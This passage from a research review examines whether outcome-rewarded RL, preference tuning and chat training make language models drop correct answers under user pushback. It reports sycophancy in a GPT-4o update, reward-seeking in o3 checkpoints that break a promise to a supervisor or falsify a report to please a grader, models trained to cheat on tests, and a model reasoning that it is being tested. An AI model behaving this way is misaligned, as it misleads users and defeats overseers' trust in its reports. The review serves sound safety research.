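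*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL. It explains this with a simulation in which a model's replies form separate clusters, and RL can move one cluster towards the rewarded answers while leaving the others in place. If replies to objections form their own cluster, they might also be left in place, but neither study tested this. None of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used includes a user who objects to an answer, so a model could keep its scores on all of them while becoming more or less willing to give way.

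Longer or less restrained training can also change a model more broadly. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all evaluations usually fell. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 without such a penalty, so a finding that RL left Tülu 3's responses to pushback unchanged might not hold for Olmo 3.

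In DeepSeek-R1's intermediate checkpoints, RL changed chat scores far more when the reward covered general requests as well as reasoning. The first RL stage, on reasoning problems, raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two benchmarks of chat quality, AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage, which added general requests and reward models, raised AIME by only 1.7 points but took AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that RL on reasoning had limited influence on benchmarks of user preference. Similarly, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that open models trained by RLVR mainly on mathematics do worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a set of varied user requests. Chat quality is only a rough proxy for pushback behaviour, since a model can write better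 replies without becoming more or less deferential.

### Side effects and habits that carry over

In Olmo 3, several behaviours changed without being a target of the reward. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL only on instructions with checkable constraints, the model got better at following them, but its score on AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary chat, fell. Mixing in general chat, scored by a judge, prevented the decline. This mixing makes Olmo 3 an impure test of verifiable rewards, but without it the developers could not count on those rewards to leave chat behaviour unchanged.

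All four of the main Olmo 3 models also scored lower on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, after the RL stage than before it. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model fell from 20.7% to 14.1%, far more than the roughly 0.2 points by which scores typically vary between runs. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's safety score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 over the first 750 steps of RL and reached 83.6 after 2,300, even though the RL data have no safety category. An RL stage can therefore alter behaviour it doesn't target, but the judge for general chat may explain part of either change, so this isn't evidence that answer checks alone caused them.

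These examples weaken the inference that pushback behaviour stays unchanged because the training includes no challengers. A more specific reply is that RL teaches general habits, such as checking one's work, that are useful well beyond the problems used in training. Shenfeld and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which RL-trained models did better than SFT-trained models on tasks outside their training data. Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model solved 51.1% of them before RL and 61.7% after, although logic puzzles made up at most a small part of its mathematics data. Such gains matter here because Yang and colleagues found that models rarely concede on puzzles they can reliably solve.

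RL on correct answers doesn't always teach a model to check its work. Ettinger and colleagues ran this kind of RL on two early base models, one of which had seen too little reasoning text in its earlier training. That model's solutions did not grow longer, and it did not learn to backtrack or verify its answers. Whether a model develops a checking habit that could carry over to conversations may therefore depend on what it learned before RL.

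Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether single-problem training carries over to user feedback, in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics. They trained one version only on single problems, and gave the others a message after each wrong answer saying that it was incorrect or badly formatted and that they should try again. When each version had up to eight turns to solve a problem, the one trained on single problems did about as well as those trained with feedback.

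The model trained on single problems may have scored well because its first answers were good, rather than because its training transferred. Its accuracy over eight turns with feedback was about the same as over eight separate attempts without any. Liu and colleagues ran the tests at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the separate attempts were probably close to one attempt repeated. Being told it was wrong therefore seems to have helped this model very little. The feedback also came only after wrong answers, when a model loses nothing by abandoning its answer, so the experiment measures correction and not capitulation.

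## The case that preference tuning and chat training bring deference back

If outcome-rewarded RL barely affects how a model responds to pushback, the rest of its training must shape those responses. Preference tuning is usually blamed, because it rewards replies people like, and people often like being agreed with. On this view, RL can give a model better answers, but the model still abandons them under pushback because another stage taught it to defer.

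### What raters and reward models prefer

The claim goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression used these comparisons to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

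Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing endorsement of the user's mistake above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is partly due to an unequal comparison, because each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the unexplained corrections were short texts written by people. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

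More recent evidence suggests that the bias in human preferences is weaker and less uniform than this account implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

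Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the margin in the Anthropic data was 14.5 points. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, it ranged from +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally reward flattery. They add that a model trained on a dataset full of users who are right could still learn that agreement itself earns reward, and might then agree with users who are wrong.

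### How optimization amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt in which the user takes a false position. The prompt can be a whole conversation, so the result also covers a user who disputes a correct answer. Training maximizes:

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

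The number β sets how hard the training pursues reward. If training could adjust the probabilities for each prompt freely, the optimum would be:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Now divide the replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Let *p* be the share that agree before training, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the averages of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing and the correcting replies. The share that agree after training is:

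new share = *p* *m*₁ / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.5 higher than every correcting one. With β = 1, *m*₁/*m*₀ is e^0.5 = 1.65, and agreement rises to 41%. It rises to 54% with β = 2 and to 76% with β = 4. If correcting replies score 0.5 higher instead, agreement falls to 14% with β = 2.

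Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first reply. A gap of 0.5 therefore means that raters choose the agreeing reply in 62% of comparisons. Training on this mild preference can raise the language model's agreement rate from 30% to 76% if it optimizes the reward strongly enough.

The same arithmetic shows how preference tuning could undo resistance without reducing accuracy. In the earlier example, the firmer model kept its answer because it still had a lead of 0.89 after a push of 2. A reward gap of 0.5 in favor of agreeing with the user, at β = 2, adds 1 to the log-odds of agreeing. If this reward applies only to replies to a challenge, the push becomes 3 and the lead becomes −0.11, so the model switches. Its first answers stay the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the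 change.

### When the result holds

Whether training increases agreement depends on the average of e^(β × reward) for each kind of reply, which gives extra weight to the highest scores. Comparing average rewards is enough when β is small, but a few very high-scoring replies can reverse the outcome when β is large. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 4. Agreeing replies have the higher average reward (1 against 0.2), and with β = 0.5 their share of all replies rises from 30% to 35%. With β = 1 their share falls to 24%, because the few corrections that score 4 now carry much more weight.

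Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias towards agreement as the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing reply, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply. They show that this average equals the reward gap if the raters' choices fit the reward model exactly. The average can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. For example, if nine in ten agreeing replies win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth wins 1%, raters choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds is −0.09 and the reward favours correction. If the fit is imperfect, the bias must be large enough to outweigh the error to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 2 points on average, a bias above 0.22 is enough.

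The increase also depends on the starting model. In the example with β = 2, a model that agrees with mistaken users 2% of the time rises to 5%, while one that starts at 30% rises to 54%. If outcome-rewarded RL made a model less inclined to agree, a later preference stage would therefore have less to amplify, though strong enough preference tuning would still produce a high rate of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions with a user's stance attached, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with three open reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and for a slightly larger share when the user disputed an earlier answer and asked "Are you sure?" The correcting replies scored higher on most of the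 rest. Shapira and colleagues then drew several replies from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on those where correcting replies had, as the theory predicts.

Some of the measured gap may come from tone, because different instructions produced the two sets of replies and reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging style. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. It explains how a bias grows, but whether a particular model becomes more deferential depends on its reward model and prompts.

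In outcome-rewarded RL, Shapira and colleagues note, a reward bias towards agreement would be a fault in the verifier.

### Which stages come after outcome-rewarded RL

For preference tuning to bring deference back, it must come after outcome-rewarded RL, as it does in some pipelines. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages for the largest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The first is SFT on long reasoning, and the second is GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third is more SFT, which teaches the model to answer with or without long reasoning and adds examples of creative writing, role-play and general questions. The last is general RL on more than 20 kinds of task.

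| | Order of stages after pre-training | When preference training happens |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | SFT, RL on reasoning, SFT, RL on reasoning and general requests | At the end of the last stage |
| **Qwen3 (largest models)** | SFT, RL on reasoning, SFT, general RL | In the last stage |
| **Tülu 3** | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Before RLVR |
| **Olmo 3** | SFT, DPO, RL with answer checks and a judge for chat | Before RL, with the judge's scores during it |

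Only DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 models could gain resistance from RL on reasoning and then lose it to preference rewards. Even in these models, the last training stage mixes several rewards. Qwen3's general RL combines fixed rules, a judge that compares replies with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Only that reward model could directly pass on raters' preference for agreement.

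DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1's preference reward model on judgments from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than directly on human judgments. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of replies four times, and DeepSeek-AI kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The reward model scores only the final summary that the user sees, not the reasoning before it, so it could change how R1 replies to an objection while putting little direct pressure on its reasoning. DeepSeek-AI used these rewards only near the end of training because, according to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training on them may lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better.

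Because the stages repeat, "later" is also ambiguous. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, points out that DeepSeek-R1's second round of SFT uses the best outputs of the model from the first RL stage, so habits from RL can survive it. The smaller Qwen3 models, including the 4-billion-parameter one that Lee tested, skip the four stages and learn to imitate larger models. That model's capitulation rate is therefore weak evidence about what each stage does.

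Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 do preference tuning before RL, so it can't undo anything RL taught. For these models, the question is whether RL removes deference that is already present. The argument therefore depends on the previous position, that RL on correct answers doesn't change how a model responds to pushback. If that is right, the model keeps whatever deference it had.

Tülu 3's chat scores fit this pattern. Lambert and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4 on AlpacaEval after SFT, 33.5 after DPO and 34.5 after RLVR, so nearly all the gain came from preference tuning. DPO also raised the model's score on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, from 46.8 to 56.1, and RLVR then lowered it to 55.0. The gain from DPO shows that preference tuning does more than teach a model to say what people want to hear. However, TruthfulQA doesn't include a user who insists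 on the misconception.

In theory, the order of preference tuning and outcome-rewarded RL might not affect how deferential the final model is. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, each training stage multiplies the probability of a reply by a factor that depends on the reply's reward. If every stage has a fixed reward and a penalty for moving away from the model it started with, two stages multiply the original probability by the same two factors in either order. Standard outcome-rewarded RL contains no user objections, so on a prompt with an objection its factor would be 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

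In real training, the stages change the same parameters, so each can partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. This gives the last stage an advantage, but the size of that advantage has to be measured. Stage-by-stage measurements disagree about where the deference comes from. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubles after DPO and persists through RLVR, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces most sycophancy to pre-training and SFT.

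### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training that made a deployed model more sycophantic is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

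According to OpenAI's longer account, the company trains its chat models with SFT and then with RL on a mixture of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

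A made-up example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting a mistaken user 0.4 higher than agreeing, while the thumbs signal scores agreeing 1.0 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the combined reward is 0.12 higher for correcting. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it is 0.16 higher for agreeing, and by the earlier formula more training will make the model more deferential. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, similarly reads the incident as over-optimization of a reward model based on user feedback, and argues that RL with several rewards tends to pursue the easiest one.

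Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the message. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture, but did not test, that a user who holds a misconception will tend to prefer a reply that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not.

The incident supports the idea that rewards based on user approval can increase sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about capitulation. OpenAI describes flattery and emotional validation, and doesn't report how often the model dropped correct answers. It also didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, since the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it presents its explanation as an early assessment. Because the rewards operated together in one RL stage, the incident is evidence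 about their relative weight, and it provides little evidence about the order of stages.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not detect the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations and in a small user trial, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company promised to add one.

### Late training can also reduce deference

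A late training stage moves a model towards the replies that earn higher rewards, and these can be replies that correct the user. OpenAI implies this in its account, where it credits one reward signal with restraining sycophancy. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models scored correction above agreement on most prompts, and selecting replies by those scores made agreement rarer on those prompts.

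Sharma and colleagues found that even a single reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the selected replies were less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the RL that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat that mistake and to praise an argument because the user liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before RL, which suggests that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning contributed too. None of these results measures how often the model capitulates.

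A better reward model would have reduced sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to endorse users' misconceptions, drew 4,096 replies to each and used a reward model to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A reward model that always preferred truthful replies would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because some sets contained no truthful reply. The researchers also got less sycophantic replies simply by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation that the reward model scored.

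Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO, an RL method, to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A language model judged the replies against a written rubric instead of an answer key. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, one rubric rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite. The social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

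After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express these values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. With a neutral rubric, the rate was 37.9%. The gap between the paired rubrics grew from 1.1 points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. These effects are small and come from one small model, and the values were selected to produce them. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. Still, the experiment is relevant to Olmo 3, whose RL stage also uses a judge for general chat. Depending on its instructions, such a judge could make the model more or less deferential while rewards for correct answers improve its mathematics.

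Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop preference training from increasing agreement. It is a penalty on replies that agree with a false claim:

penalty = (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀), or zero if that is negative

In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. This prevents an increase but does not remove the deference the model started with. The paper proves this result but does not train a model with the penalty. In practice, a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement and would have to know which users are wrong. An answer key shows who is wrong in mathematics, but not in most of what people discuss with a chatbot. Penalizing all agreement would remove the need to know who is wrong, but it would lower the correction rate, because the model would also resist users who had found a real mistake.

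Chat training need not leave a model highly agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models on single messages that invited undeserved agreement, and the rates of agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the bottom. But a model that rarely agrees with such messages may still fail to defend an answer it has already given. In Li and colleagues' eight rounds of false challenges, Claude 4.5 was worse than GPT-4o at keeping its correct answers.

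## The case that outcome rewards can make a model more deferential

An answer key rewards any process that ends in the right answer. A model can get there by solving the problem, or sometimes by working out what its grader will accept. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a test program, an answer key or another model. A model that learns to look for clues about the expected answer might treat a user's opinion as one of them. Outcome-rewarded RL could then make the model more deferential, even if no reward depended on pleasing anyone.

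Suppose unit tests decide the reward for a function that sorts a list. A model that guesses that the tests include an empty list, and handles that case, scores higher than one that doesn't. This guess is harmless and usually helps the user. But the same habit of guessing what is being tested could cause trouble when a model correctly says that the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210 and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." The model could treat the reply as a sign that the expected answer isn't 210.

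Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns reward just by being good at arithmetic is not a reward-seeker. They hypothesize that outcome-based RL is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader helps a model earn reward under almost any reward function. Reward-seeking could lead to capitulation only if it carried over to ordinary conversation and the model took the user's view as evidence of the grader's.

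### Teaching a model what its grader likes

A reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore altered what models believed about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented claims about what the grader rewards as fact. The documents did not describe how AI models respond, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

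Teaching a model only the grader's preferences would give an ambiguous result. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to for-loops, and then writes more comprehensions. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers had this problem in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using them.

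They solved it by giving the grader an opponent with the opposite preference, and by teaching a second copy of the model the reverse. For a feature *f*, such as comprehensions:

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the opponent does not) − (rate of *f* when the opponent prefers *f* and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered four parties: the grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation as a control. They also covered three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or failing at once. Combining the six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions gave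 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, which the researchers ran on 14 coding evaluations.

The average gap in the grader's favour over users, leadership and EU law grew between the early and late checkpoints, with an estimated probability of 1.000 that each of the three increases was real. The gaps among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

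In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then can't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

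| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed little, while documents describing one that rewards honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. In a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, the gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

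Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more room to recall them. Højmark and colleagues checked these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On comprehensions, the mean grader gap was 33 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in its cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less strongly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

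### What the o3 result implies about users

These experiments are good evidence that RL made one model more sensitive to its grader. They are much weaker evidence about deference to users, because they measured coding style and honesty rather than how the model responds when someone disputes a correct answer. The "users" in the documents were also a worldwide community of programmers with coding preferences, not a person objecting in the conversation.

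The method gave mixed results for users even when the researchers knew what to expect. To validate it, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The grader and leadership versions favoured their own targets in all four evaluations. The user version favoured the user over the grader on short Python problems but leaned slightly towards the grader in the other three evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison between user and grader is still the least well validated of those they used.

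In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model and one of the few whose training stages outsiders can compare. vigji tested checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect, so the o3 result can't be assumed to hold for every model with an RLVR stage. Olmo 3's RL stage may have been too short, or the model too small, for reward-seeking to develop.

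### How a habit spreads during RL

A habit can spread during RL simply by occurring more often in successful attempts, as checking did in the earlier example. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how fast this happens. Let *p* be the share of attempts that show some trait, and let an attempt's growth be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then:

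change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average growth with the trait − average growth without it)

If 5% of attempts show the trait and their average growth is 0.2 higher than that of the rest, the share rises to 5.95%. The same difference raises a starting share of 50% to 55%, but it has no effect if no attempts show the trait.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulated policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how common a separate trait was among the better actions. Training made the trait more common when it was associated with better actions and less common when it was associated with worse ones.

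A model can look for clues to the expected answer while solving a single problem. If attempts that do this score better, RL will make the habit more common, and it may then influence how the model handles an objection. Standard outcome-rewarded RL can't directly reinforce giving way to an objection, because that never happens during training.

The variety of training problems matters too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments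 are diverse enough.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, and each adds 0.01 to the log-odds of any habit that helped. With a single environment, a trick that works only there gains 10 in log-odds, as much as a general strategy does. With 100 environments and 10 updates in each, a trick that works in only one environment gains just 0.1, while the general strategy still gains 10, enough to take it from 0.1% of attempts to about 96%.

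Checking one's work also helps across environments. Varied training could therefore strengthen both this habit, which the optimistic position relies on, and the habit of guessing what the grader will reward, which worries Højmark and colleagues. The theory alone isn't enough to predict which would grow faster. Checking probably works better when the grader is an accurate answer key and the prompt contains few clues to the answer, and guessing when the tests are incomplete or the prompt reveals something about them.

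### Is the user the grader?

Even a strongly reward-seeking model does not necessarily defer to users. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. The model distinguishes the grader from the user and ignores the user's request. If it believed its sum would be graded against an answer key, it should keep its answer of 210 however often the user objected.

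A model can instead defer to users when it predicts that the grader will reward agreement. In another transcript, a model recognised that it was in a test and reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers picked both transcripts by hand, so the transcripts show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

A model might also treat a user's objection as if it came from the grader. In the earlier example, an objection from a rather unreliable user lowered a model's chance of being right from 95% to 86%. If the model instead treats the objection as coming from a grader that objects to 95% of wrong answers and only 2% of right ones, the same 95% chance falls to 29%, and the model should look for another answer. Training that gives feedback only after wrong answers would encourage the model to read objections this way, because every objection in that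 training is correct.

Researchers could tell these models apart by changing who marks the answer while keeping the conversation the same. One copy of a model would learn that the user's rating decides the score, and another that the score comes from an answer key the user has never seen. A third would learn nothing about marking. The user would dispute a correct answer in the same words with each copy. A reward-seeking model should give in more often when the user's rating counts than when the key does. The third copy would show what the model assumes by default. If it gave in about as often as the answer-key copy, that would mean the model separates the user from the grader. If it gave in about as often as the user-rating copy, that would mean the model treats the user as the grader. If all three copies gave in equally often, beliefs about the grader would not explain the model's deference.

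Running this test before and after the RL stage would show whether RL changed the default. The model should learn about the marking from fine-tuning documents rather than the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may discount it, or recognise a test and do what the evaluator seems to want. They suggest their method could also measure other dispositions that are hard to test for this reason.

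### Following a planted answer in Olmo 3

A simpler experiment shows how Olmo 3's use of a hint changes across training stages. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot compared the pretrained, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints on 100 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Each prompt contained a block of metadata that listed a wrong letter as the answer, next to a "success rate" of 0.73. To select questions the base model could answer, Dhoot kept only those answered correctly at least twice in four attempts without the hint. Each checkpoint then answered every question 20 times.

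The base model gave the planted answer in about one in ten attempts. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, then fell slightly after DPO and marginally further after RLVR. A smaller test on 60 questions from GPQA, a harder science benchmark, showed the same rise at SFT and decline afterwards.

After RLVR, Olmo 3 followed what looked like a leaked answer key slightly less often. If RLVR had taught the model to look for the grader's expected answer, it should have followed the key more often, so the drop fits the failed replication. But the later checkpoints may also have been more likely to stick to their own answers. The measure also counts every reply that gives the letter planted in the key, even if the model would have chosen it without the hint.

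The way the checkpoints followed the hint changed more than how often they followed it. In about half of the cases after SFT, the model derived the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and gave the metadata's answer anyway. After DPO, it more often altered a calculation or reinterpreted the question so that the planted answer seemed to follow. After RLVR, it tended to cite other parts of the metadata, such as the success rate (72% of the cases, according to an estimate that the model Claude produced from the transcripts). An RL-trained model that rarely follows hints may therefore still reason from clues when it does follow one.

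Following a hint differs from giving way to pushback, because the hint comes before the model answers, and from metadata rather than a person who disagrees. A model might reasonably give more weight to an apparent answer key than to a user who gives no reason. It might also ignore metadata but give way in conversation. For instance, Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose at the RL stage where its hint-following was lowest.

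## Which training stage changes the behaviour: comparisons of released checkpoints

Testing one model before and after its RL stage avoids most of the confounds in comparing a reasoning model with a conventional one. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested open models this way, and two of the studies used the same released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. In both models, most of the capitulation remained after RLVR. The studies' results differ on how much capitulation preference tuning adds and on whether base models capitulate at all, largely because the studies challenged the models in different ways.

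### Three test designs

*Don't Blame The Preferences* covers Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model with no RLVR stage. Its pushback test, an existing benchmark called SycEval, used 500 grade-school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. Each model could write up to 756 tokens per reply. Another language model then wrote rebuttals, arguing for a wrong answer if the tested model had been right and for the correct answer if it had been wrong. The rebuttals had four strengths: a plain assertion, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation. The researchers presented each strength both as a reply to the model's answer and in a new conversation, before the question.

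Only two of those eight combinations are pushback in the strict sense of a reply that offers no evidence. These are the plain assertion and the claim of expertise, when made after the model has answered. The other six supply fake evidence or come before the model has answered. The published rates pool all eight.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints were four stages of OLMo-2, three of Tülu 3, and the base and released versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model gave single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The user then wrote either "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" or "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option.

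*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues, controls best for differences in accuracy. It used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. The drawback is that the questions are easy, since only 7.3% of the exam passed this filter. The study used 17 challenges, of which 11 named no option ("That's wrong! Try again.") and six named a wrong one. Models had to give their second reply as a letter, within 10 tokens.

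The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each checkpoint dropped. Yao and colleagues plot their results as curves over five bands of firmness, so the table gives only the direction of change for their results.

| Study and model | Challenge | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Blame The Preferences*: Olmo 3 | Named alternative, often with fake evidence | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
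| Same study: Tülu 3 | Same | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Same study: SmolLM3 | Same | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Blank and colleagues: Olmo 3 | Bare | – | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Same study: Olmo 3 | Named alternative | – | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Same study: Tülu 3 | Bare | – | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Same study: Tülu 3 | Named alternative | – | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Yao and colleagues: Tülu 3 | Bare | 20 or less in every band | Highest of the four | Lower than SFT | Lower than SFT |
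| Same study: OLMo-2 | Bare | Not measurable | Lowest of the three | Higher | Highest |

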